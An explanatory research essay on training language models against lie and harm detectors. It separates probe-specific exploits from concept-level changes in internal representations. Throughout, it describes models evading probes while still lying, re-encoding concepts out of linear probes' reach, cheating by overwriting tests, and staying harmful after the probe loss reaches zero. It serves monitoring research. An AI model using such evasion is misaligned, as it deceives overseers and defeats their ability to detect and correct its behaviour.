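# Detector-specific exploits and concept-level representation change in models trained against detectors

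## How detectors work and how they enter training

In AI safety, a detector is a classifier that scores a language model's text or internal activations for an unwanted property, such as dishonesty or cheating. Developers mostly use detectors to monitor models. Some now also train models to get lower scores, hoping to reduce the unwanted behaviour, but sometimes the score falls without the behaviour declining.

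Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one question, the model is the assistant inside a smartphone app. Its instructions include an internal log showing that on September 1st the app recommended age-inappropriate content to under-age users. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive answer denies that there was one and adds that app usage is up 12%.

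Suppose a developer has trained this assistant against a lie detector until its average score is nearly zero, but a manual review of transcripts shows the assistant still telling the CFO that nothing happened. That lie detector is now of little use. The developer also has other detectors, perhaps a second lie detector built by another team and a detector for sabotage. Whether they can still be trusted depends on why the first detector's score fell. If the model learned to exploit a blind spot specific to that detector, the others may still work. If training changed how the model represents dishonesty, several detectors may have failed together. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what a detector computes and what training can change.

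### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below. A model with 30 layers that writes a 64-token reply produces 1,920 of these vectors, each typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

Single numbers in h seldom have an obvious meaning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the whole vector, and the simplest kind is linear:

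p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives a total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score depends only on how far h lies along that direction, so h can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

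To find w and b, a developer collects activations from labelled examples and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to train a deception probe. They feed the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and fit the probe to tell the two apart. They leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe therefore learns the contrast between the two instructions, which may not match lying in general. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) discuss a simpler method that requires no fitting. It subtracts the average activation without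 the concept from the average activation with it, and uses the difference as the direction.

A detector must give a single score to a response of many tokens. Cundy and Gleave read only the final token, at the middle layer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, average the activations over all the tokens the model generated. A short harmful passage in a very long text barely changes this average, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

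One reason to keep probes simple, according to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction in the model. Simple probes also cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added cost is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to catch misuse, put that cost at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same job. Developers also use language models as detectors, usually by giving one a transcript and asking it for a grade. This kind of detector has access only to the text, not to the activations behind it.

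### Thresholds, true positives and AUROC

To act on a detector's scores, a developer sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad cases. When most traffic is innocent, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million honest responses a day flags 10,000 of them. Developers therefore often choose a false positive rate first, set the threshold to match it on examples they did not use to fit the probe, and then report the true positive rate at that threshold. Cundy and Gleave mostly set the false positive rate between 0.01% and 10%. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*,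 Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) generally used 5%.

In a toy example, a lie detector gives ten honest answers the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.72, and gives five lies the scores 0.30, 0.55, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.50 flags four of the five lies and one of the ten honest answers, so the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. A developer who will tolerate no false positives has to raise the threshold to just above 0.72, which catches only three of the lies, or 60%.

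AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The example has 5 lies and 10 honest answers, which make 50 pairs. The lie at 0.30 scores higher than seven honest answers, the lie at 0.55 scores higher than nine, and the other three score higher than all ten. The lie therefore scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

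The two measures can diverge, which matters once training has pushed scores down. Suppose training halves every score in the example, for lies and honest answers alike. The highest lie now scores 0.475, so the old threshold of 0.50 catches nothing. Lower scores alone don't show that the detector is broken, though, because the ranking has not changed and the AUROC is still 0.92. A developer who moves the threshold to 0.25 again catches 80% of the lies at a 10% false positive rate. Conversely, a detector with a respectable AUROC may catch few lies at a false positive rate of 1%, because AUROC gives equal weight to every pair, including pairs that matter only at thresholds nobody would use.

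A detector that works well on one kind of lie can fail on another. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built with the default pair of instructions on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. It reached an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset in which the model was explicitly told to lie. On questions that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, the same probe reached 0.374, which is worse than chance because the lies tended to score lower than the honest answers. No one had trained the model against this probe, so a developer who finds a detector missing lies after training should check whether it caught lies of that kind before training.

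### Three routes into training

A model is under detector pressure when training gives it a better loss or reward for a lower detector score. The general worry is Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Penalising an internal pattern can make the probe miss it. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a November 2026 article for TIME, Booth reports that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers. What the pressure acts on depends on how the detector enters training.

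**A penalty with a gradient.** The most direct method adds the score to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned a small Gemma model on toxic internet comments with

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

where the language-modelling loss measures how badly the model predicts the comments, p(h) is a probe's toxicity score at layer 20, and λ sets how much the score counts. The probe's own weights stay frozen. At each step the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight in the model, the effect of a small change on the total loss. For the probe's term, this calculation runs backwards through the probe into the activation, and from there into the layers that produced it. The gradient of p with respect to h is p(1 − p)w. In other words, the quickest way to lower the score is to push the activation straight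 back along the probe's own direction.

The comments come from a fixed dataset, so training can reduce this penalty only by changing the model's activations. Those changes may well affect what the model writes later, as the developer hopes, but no term in the loss depends on that.

**A reward computed from the score.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) defines the new reward as r − λs, where r is the old reward, s is the detector's score and λ is the weight on that score. Wong and colleagues compared several ways of using the score in a coding task where the model could cheat by overwriting the tests of its own work. One version subtracted a penalty proportional to the score, and another subtracted a fixed penalty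 from the reward of every response that scored above the threshold. A gentler version dropped flagged responses from the training data.

What can the model change here? Fel and colleagues answer by splitting the gradient of an expected penalty into two terms. In simplified notation, with c(y) for the penalty on response y and π(y) for the probability that the model writes it,

∇E[c(y)] = E[c(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇c(y)]

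The log π term changes which responses the model tends to write, while the ∇c term changes the penalty on a response without changing its text. Ordinary reward training treats the score as a constant and keeps only the log π term, so it favours responses that scored low, whether they were honest or just well phrased. If the developer also lets the gradient flow through the score, both terms apply, and training acts directly on the activations, as it does with Wehner and Fritz's penalty.

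It also matters whose activations the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own factual errors, using rewards from probes that read a frozen copy of the original model. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the model being trained can improve its reward only by writing something different. Wong and colleagues instead read the activations of the model being trained. Fel and colleagues point out that cutting off the ∇c term does not keep those activations fixed, because they change whenever the model's weights do. The same sentence can therefore score lower later in training, even though no gradient passed through the probe.

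**Labelling preferred responses.** A detector can also be used only before training, to label preference data. In a separate experiment, Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each of 10,000 prompts and marked the one with the lowest probe score as "chosen" and the one with the highest as "rejected". They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The scores come from the model before DPO and stay fixed, so changing its activations on a given text doesn't improve that text's score. Training instead teaches the model to favour texts like those that scored low.

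In their version, Cundy and Gleave deliberately label the data so that the model still has an incentive to lie. They assume that hurried human raters prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth unless the detector flags the lie. A truthful answer scores 1, a flagged lie −1, and an unflagged lie 2. These scores determine how likely the label is to favour each answer, and it favours an unflagged lie over the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then train the model on the labels, either with DPO or by fitting a separate reward model to them and running reinforcement learning against it. With reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new responses, so it can search for wordings that the reward model scores like undetected lies.

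If we take these values at face value and assume the model lies at random, a detector that catches a share t of lies gives the average lie a reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This is more than the 1 for honesty only if t is below one third, so a detector that catches 80% of lies makes random lying worse than honesty. But a model that has found a type of lie the detector misses earns 2 every time it tells one, whatever the overall true positive rate.

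Most reinforcement learning of this kind also subtracts a KL penalty, β · KL(π‖π₀), from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities over responses, π, move away from those of the starting model, π₀, and β sets its weight. Because the penalty compares these probabilities and not the models' activations, the activations can change even when the penalty stays small.

### What can lower a score

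In the example of the assistant and the CFO, the average score may have fallen because the assistant now reports the incident, in which case the behaviour is better and the training has worked. The score may also have fallen because the assistant still denies the incident but in different words, for example in a longer, more businesslike reply of a kind the probe always scored low. Or the assistant may give the same denial word for word, but with different activations.

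Wong and colleagues separate the effect of changed wording from that of changed activations by scoring the same text twice, once on the original model's activations and once on the trained model's. Suppose denials score 0.90 on average before training and 0.20 after it. When the developer runs the new denials through the original model, they score 0.60. Wording then accounts for 0.30 of the drop, and changed activations account for the other 0.40. The developer can't tell from either figure whether a different probe would also have missed those denials.

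## What it means for a model to represent a concept

Almost any training changes a model's activations, so changed activations don't by themselves show that the model represents dishonesty differently. To show that, a developer must specify what the representation was before training and what would count as the same one afterwards. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal state of a model, which is too broad for this purpose. Philosophers of cognitive science use it for a state that stands in for some feature of the world or the input, and that helps explain the system's behavior because it stands in for that feature.

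### Criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns philosophers' use of "represent" into tests for language models. In Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation can misrepresent the property.

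A probe tests whether a model's activations carry information about a concept. Suppose half of a set of answers are lies, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer is a lie. If a probe's average loss on new answers is 0.3 bits, the activations must carry at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about lying. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

Representing a property incorrectly differs from not representing it at all. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may do so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT's activations usually track parts of speech, and that later layers process the activation for "waltzes" as they would process a verb's. If the explanation is right and a researcher changes only that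 activation, so that it represents a noun, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of misrepresentation should be a criterion for representation. The usual argument for it is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies that a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the criterion redundant for truth, since any model that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. Still, a developer whose detector misses a lie will want to know whether the model has no representation of dishonesty or has one that is wrong about this lie.

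Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's representation of truth as a belief. The representation should be accurate and the model should use it, which roughly matches Harding's first two criteria. It should also be coherent, meaning that rewording a sentence doesn't change the reading and that a statement and its negation get opposite readings. Finally, it should be uniform, meaning that the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and any other subject. In their earlier work, probes failed the coherence condition. They identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, but this fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples.

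### Control tasks

By 2019, researchers had trained probes for many linguistic properties and often took high accuracy as evidence that the model encoded the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that the probe itself learns. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples.

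In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks", Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. No grammatical pattern connects the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

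| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points higher on random ones. This shows that 97% accuracy is compatible with a good deal of memorising, even for a linear probe, but not that ELMo fails to encode parts of speech.

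Later work has questioned what the random tags measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied the method to a probe built from a prompt and reports 74.5% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a model's activations can't encode random tags, so that any success on them must come from the probe. Harding uses control tasks more narrowly, to show whether a probe can memorise a list of words. Later layers of a model presumably don't read a property that way, so a probe that can is a poor guide to what those layers do.

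Researchers still use the method, with controls that fit the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so the real probes used information beyond position. For a lie detector, a developer could give each scenario in the data (the smartphone app, a bank, a hospital) a coin-flip label. If a probe learns those labels easily, some of its accuracy on lies may come from recognising scenarios.

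### Amnesic probing

A selective probe still shows only that the information is there. To find out whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the information and watched what happened to the model's predictions. They fitted a linear probe to BERT's activations and then removed the probe's direction from each one:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

with w scaled to length 1. After this step w·h′ is zero for every input, so that probe can no longer tell inputs apart. They fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the rest of the model and measured how often it predicted the right word.

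Deleting any directions can damage the model, so one control removed an equal number of random directions. Another gave the model back the labels for the deleted property and retrained its final step, to test whether losing that property explained the damage.

Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after random removal. Giving the labels back raised it to 92.7%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above where it started. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much removing the property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

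In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, so BERT made some use of that information. They had also deleted it only at the end of the network. Deleting phrase-boundary information in the middle layers affected the prediction of hidden words somewhat more. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer where the information was deleted and the layers after it.

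Deleting a probe's direction to test whether a model uses a concept works only if the probe has found the right direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may not find it, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose a model has one feature for gender and another for profession, and the two correlate in the data. A probe for gender can still put some weight on profession if this separates the borderline cases more widely. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the profession feature, and the resulting drop in performance looks like evidence that the model was using gender.

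Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original experiments. Their rerun needed more deletions, 765 for fine-grained parts of speech, and random deletion reduced accuracy to 4.9%, while targeted deletion reduced it only to 14.6%. By the original method's own control, this result is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes a single direction per tag, computed from the average activations. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a concept, gave a similar result. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, though the original figures overstated how much.

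Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. Their criticism applies less to the phrase-boundary finding, because the original method's fault is that it deletes too much, and here the deletion did no harm. But the deletion may have left traces that no linear probe can detect.

### Causal intervention

Amnesic probing is one form of causal intervention, in which a researcher alters an activation partway through the computation and lets the model continue. Instead of deleting a direction, the researcher can push along it:

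h′ = h + αw

where α sets how far and which way. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which a model had to say whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. Marks and Tegmark located a candidate direction for truth, moved the activation from the true side to the false side, and checked what probability the model then gave to the words "True" and "False". If such changes systematically make its answers worse, the model was probably using that direction to encode truth.

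A change in behaviour shows that a model uses a concept only if the concept predicts that change. In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If deleting the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its behaviour has changed, but it still gives the singular verb the higher probability. Harding also asks that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the deletion, since one activation carries information about many things.

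In the example of the assistant and the CFO, pushing the activations towards honesty should make the assistant report the incident without changing its figure for app usage. The effect of pushing along a direction for truth is harder to interpret because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does. If an intervention made the assistant encode that no incident had taken place, the assistant would still deny the incident, but it would no longer be lying.

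A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction, because later layers may make up for the change. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. Conversely, a large push can move activations outside their normal range and cause strange behaviour that has little to do with the concept. Harding suggests checking the effect layer by layer instead of only in the final output.

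### Three hard cases

These criteria describe a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein choose not to require a representation to stay stable while training changes the weights, so applying the criteria to a change in representation takes some judgement.

Suppose that lies shift the original model's activations along two directions, A and B, and that training removes the shift along A. A probe that reads A now fails, while one that reads B still works. The representation has changed if later layers were using A. Otherwise, A was a by-product, like the information about phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer, and the representation is intact. Deleting only A is not enough to test this, because A and B may be redundant, in which case deleting either one alone has no effect.

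A critic could object that A and B were never one concept. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, and one of their hypotheses is that models have no unified truth feature. If A marks denials and B marks flattery, the model has lost one concept and kept another. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should allow for several vehicles of representation in one network, but that doesn't tell us when two directions carry the same concept. The best available test is to push along each direction and compare the model's behaviour. If both produce the same lies in the same situations, there is little reason to count two concepts.

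Next, suppose training moves the concept from layer 15 to layer 22, where it affects answers just as before. The representation's content (what it stands for) stays the same, but its vehicle (the state that carries it) changes. Detectors can read only the vehicle, and every probe on layer 15 that relied on the old encoding now fails, so this should count as a change in how the model encodes the concept.

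This answer makes it too easy for a representation to count as changed. In principle, one could rotate all the activations at a layer and adjust the surrounding weights so that every output stays exactly the same. The old probes would stop working, but it would be odd to say that the model now thinks of dishonesty differently. This is a good reason to say whether a concept's content or its encoding has changed. Differences in probe accuracy can also be poor evidence that a representation has moved. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may only make individual words easier to recognise.

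Finally, the assistant might keep its concept of deception but stop applying it to its own denial that anything unusual has happened. Its activations would still separate forged invoices and fake reviews from honest work, and later layers would still use that difference, but the activation for the denial would fall among those for honest answers. By Harding's criteria, the model would still represent deception but would misrepresent the denial as honest. If so, moving that activation back to the deceptive side should make the assistant treat the denial as it treats other lies.

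One can object that what a concept covers is part of what it is. An assistant that doesn't count any denial that protects the company as deception may have replaced the concept of deception with a narrower one, such as deception that harms the company, and may be applying the narrower concept without error. Harding accepts that when two properties correlate too closely to separate, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Here the two properties can be separated, because they classify these denials differently. A single exempted denial looks like a mistake and a broad, regular class of them looks more like a new concept, but the criteria don't specify where to draw the line. In either case, a probe that reads the model's concept perfectly will score an exempted denial as honest.

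## Two explanations of a lowered score

Real probes measure a model's concept imperfectly. Their weights reflect partly the direction the model uses for the concept and partly other features that helped separate the developer's examples. Training can lower the score through either part, so a score that falls while the behaviour continues has two possible explanations.

### What a probe's weights contain

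Let u be the direction from which later layers read the concept, scaled to length 1. One can write the weights of any linear probe as

w = a·u + e

where a is how strongly the probe follows u, and e, the probe's error, is everything in w at right angles to u. If training changes an activation by Δh, the probe's total changes by

w·Δh = a(u·Δh) + e·Δh

In a detector-specific exploit, the activation moves along e. This lowers the total but doesn't change the component along u that later layers read. In a concept-level representation change, training alters the difference along u between cases with the concept and cases without it. Every detector that relies on u then loses signal, even a carefully built one.

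Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, split the weights of image classifiers in nearly the same way. Their reference direction runs between the average images of the two classes, and they measure a classifier's error by the angle between its weights and that direction. This angle can become very large with almost no loss of accuracy. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in two directions, with a million times less variance in one than in the other. Tilting the weights towards the low-variance direction, from 9° to 81°, changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately tilts the weights of a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s in this way. Pixels at the edge of these images are never lit, so extra weight on them doesn't affect accuracy,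 but it lets someone fool the classifier by changing those pixels slightly.

High accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence about the size of e. A probe may put a large weight on a direction in which activations hardly varied when the developer fitted the probe, and training may then push activations in that direction.

An error also has to be systematic before a model can exploit it. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with unsystematic errors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that were equally or more accurate before training.

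Calling e an error is a simplification. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a probe's weights and the direction along which the classes differ are different things, even for an ideal linear probe. Suppose the first number in an activation encodes lying, and financial topics raise both the first and second numbers by the same amount. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of the topic. Its weight on the second number is at right angles to u and makes the probe more accurate, but it also makes the probe exploitable, because training can lower the score by raising only the second number.

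It is also hard to find u. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions that separate code headings from reasoning headings in a 70-billion-parameter model, and steered along each to reduce tool use. A linear probe separated the headings perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering along its direction only reduced average tool use to 1.235. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of heading reduced it to 0.235. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes and average differences pointed in quite different directions but classified a medical model's failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%). Developers therefore have to intervene on the model to learn how much of a probe is error.

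### An example in four coordinates

Suppose an activation has only four numbers and the model encodes lying in the first, so u = (1, 0, 0, 0). Honest answers sit at (0, 0, 0, 0) and lies at (2, 0, 0, 0). Two teams build lie detectors with the weights

A = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)
B = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)

and flag any total above 1. Both detectors give a lie 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and an honest answer 0, so both look perfect. Their weights are each about 37° away from u, but in different directions.

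A developer now trains the model against A. In one possible outcome, lies move to (2, −2, 0, 0). A's total falls to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, below the threshold, while B's stays at 1.6. The first number is still 2, so the model encodes lying as it did before. This is a detector-specific exploit, and the developer can keep using B.

In another outcome, lies move to (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5). Both detectors now give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although nobody trained the model against B. A refit detector with the weights (0.7, 0, 0, 0.7) gives lies 0.35 + 1.05 = 1.4 and catches them again. The move is a concept-level change if later layers have also started to use the fourth number, which can't be determined from the refit detector. If later layers still use only the first number, the model now encodes lying more weakly and the fourth number is a by-product.

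A's total is 0.4 in both outcomes, so a developer who has only A can't tell them apart.

### Errors that detectors share

A third team trains detector C on the same data as A. C has most of A's error and a little of its own, and its weights are (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0).

| Detector | Lie before training | After the exploit of A | After the concept-level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
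| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The exploit of A also lowers C's score below the threshold, even though the model's representation of lying hasn't changed. This happens because A and C both give weight to the second number. That weight is a shared artefact, an error common to several detectors that a single change can exploit. A concept-level change would also be expected to make detectors fail together, so joint failure alone doesn't establish that one has occurred. A developer who has A and C but not B sees every detector fail and may wrongly conclude that the model has changed its concept of lying.

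The simplest of several reasons that separately built detectors can share errors is that they were trained on the same data. In the proof by Kumar and colleagues, the probe's error comes from borderline examples in its training data, so another team that trains the same kind of probe on the same examples will reproduce the error.

Detectors can fail together even when none of them has access to activations. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge and then gave its answers to three other judges not used in training. In three training runs, the original judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the others' dropped by 34%, 33% and 30%. The judges read only text, so a change in the model's activations could affect them only by changing what the model wrote. All four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompting might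 have avoided the problem.

Detectors can also share an outdated threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) describes fine-tuning a Llama model against a harmfulness probe with frozen weights. The probe's loss went to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests. According to the paper, the activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones fell on the safe side of the fixed threshold. A new linear probe could still separate the two groups as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 on the original model.

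In the four-coordinate example, this is like subtracting 1.5 from the first number of every activation. Lies move to (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and honest answers to (−1.5, 0, 0, 0). All three detectors then score lies at 0.4 and honest answers at −1.2, so they miss every lie, but the gap between the two scores is still 1.6. It makes more sense to treat the old threshold as a shared artefact than to call this a concept-level change, because the difference between lies and honest answers carries the information about lying, and that difference is the same. This holds even though the activations have moved along u and later layers may have had to adjust. Moving the threshold from 1 to −0.4 repairs all three detectors without changing their weights.

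### Relocation, re-encoding and removal

Concept-level changes differ in what a developer would need to detect the concept again.

**Relocation** moves the concept to another direction or layer, where a refit linear probe can still detect it. The move to (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5) is a partial relocation, and a move to (0, 0, 0, 2) would be complete. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also describes runs in which the developer updated the probe after every training step. The probe's weights turned by up to about 90°, yet fresh linear probes worked nearly as well on the trained models as on the originals. This looks like relocation, but many different weights can separate the same cases, so a probe can turn further than the direction the model uses.

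**Re-encoding** keeps the information in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose half of all lies move to (0, 0, 0, 2) and the other half to (0, 0, 0, −2), while honest answers stay at zero. Whether a linear probe puts a positive or negative weight on the fourth number, it ranks half of the lies above the honest answers and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that squares the fourth number gives every lie 4 and every honest answer 0. Later layers can similarly recover the size of the number with two simple units, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. A LessWrong post, *toy model of activation obfuscation*, describes a small network that learned to hide a value from linear probes at one layer and still used it in later layers.

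**Removal** means that the model's activations no longer differ between lies and honest answers, except in ways unrelated to lying, so no detector can use them to identify lies.

Repair becomes harder in the same order. After relocation, a developer needs only labelled examples and a new linear probe. After re-encoding, the developer needs a more flexible probe, whose accuracy is harder to trust. After removal, no probe will help, so the developer has to rely on the model's outputs.

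### Can a model lie without representing the lie?

If a model's behaviour still depends on a concept, the concept is unlikely to have been removed from its activations. Later layers compute their results from these activations, so if two situations produce the same activations at every token position in some layer, everything the model computes after that layer is also the same, apart from random sampling.

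Suppose the smartphone assistant from the earlier example reports server outages frankly but denies having recommended age-inappropriate content. Its activations must distinguish the two cases until the answer is settled. That information doesn't have to be at the token or layer the developer probes, because a model can also pass it forward through other tokens. So if every probe fails at one location while the assistant keeps lying selectively, relocation and re-encoding are better explanations than removal.

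The behaviour may not need the concept, although this argument assumes that it does. The assistant could have learned to deny anything that its log marks as a child-safety incident. It would then have to recognise such incidents, but it wouldn't have to represent its own answer as dishonest. A coding model that overwrote the tests on every problem wouldn't even have to tell cheating from honest work. A model could also use a concept in its earlier layers and then discard it. Once the assistant has settled on a denial, the remaining layers only have to choose the words, and a probe on those layers may not detect the decision to lie.

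The more flexible the deceptive behaviour is, the more the model has to represent to produce it. An assistant that always replies "nothing unusual" can do so from habit. One that keeps its story consistent when the CFO asks follow-up questions has to keep track of what really happened, and one that lies only when it's unlikely to be caught also has to represent its chance of being caught. Even then, the argument supports a representation of the facts and the situation more strongly than a separate representation of dishonesty. A probe for the facts should therefore be harder to defeat by removing the representation it reads than a probe for deceptive intent.

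There is also some evidence that training tends to leave the concept in place even when the model's behaviour no longer depends on it. In the runs with updated harmfulness probes, models became much less harmful, often by interpreting harmful requests as harmless ones. One model, asked about making a bomb, wrote a recipe for a "bomb" of a dish. A fresh probe gave the recipe a low average score but still scored the word "bomb" highest. These runs lasted only 50 steps and penalised drift from the original model on ordinary requests, so longer or less restrained training might remove more of the concept.

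### Are these really two mechanisms?

One could object that exploits and concept-level changes are just the ends of a scale. Every real probe has some weight along u and some error, so a gradient passed through the probe moves the representation along both. In the example, moving a lie 1.5 units back along A, as the gradient does, takes it from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0.8, −0.9, 0, 0), and A's total falls from 1.6 to 0.10. Of the 1.5 points lost, 0.96 come from the first number and 0.54 from the second, so by this count the change is 64% concept-level and 36% exploit.

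The objection is correct about real probes, but a developer can measure how much of a lowered score comes from concept-level change. B has the same weight as A on the first number and none on the second, so its total falls only by the concept-level part, from 1.6 to 0.64. That drop of 0.96 is 64% of A's drop of 1.5. For a single push of this kind, the share is the squared cosine of Tanay and Griffin's angle, here 0.8². Knowing whether the share is 64% or 5% helps a developer a lot in deciding which other detectors to trust, even if it is never 0 or 100%.

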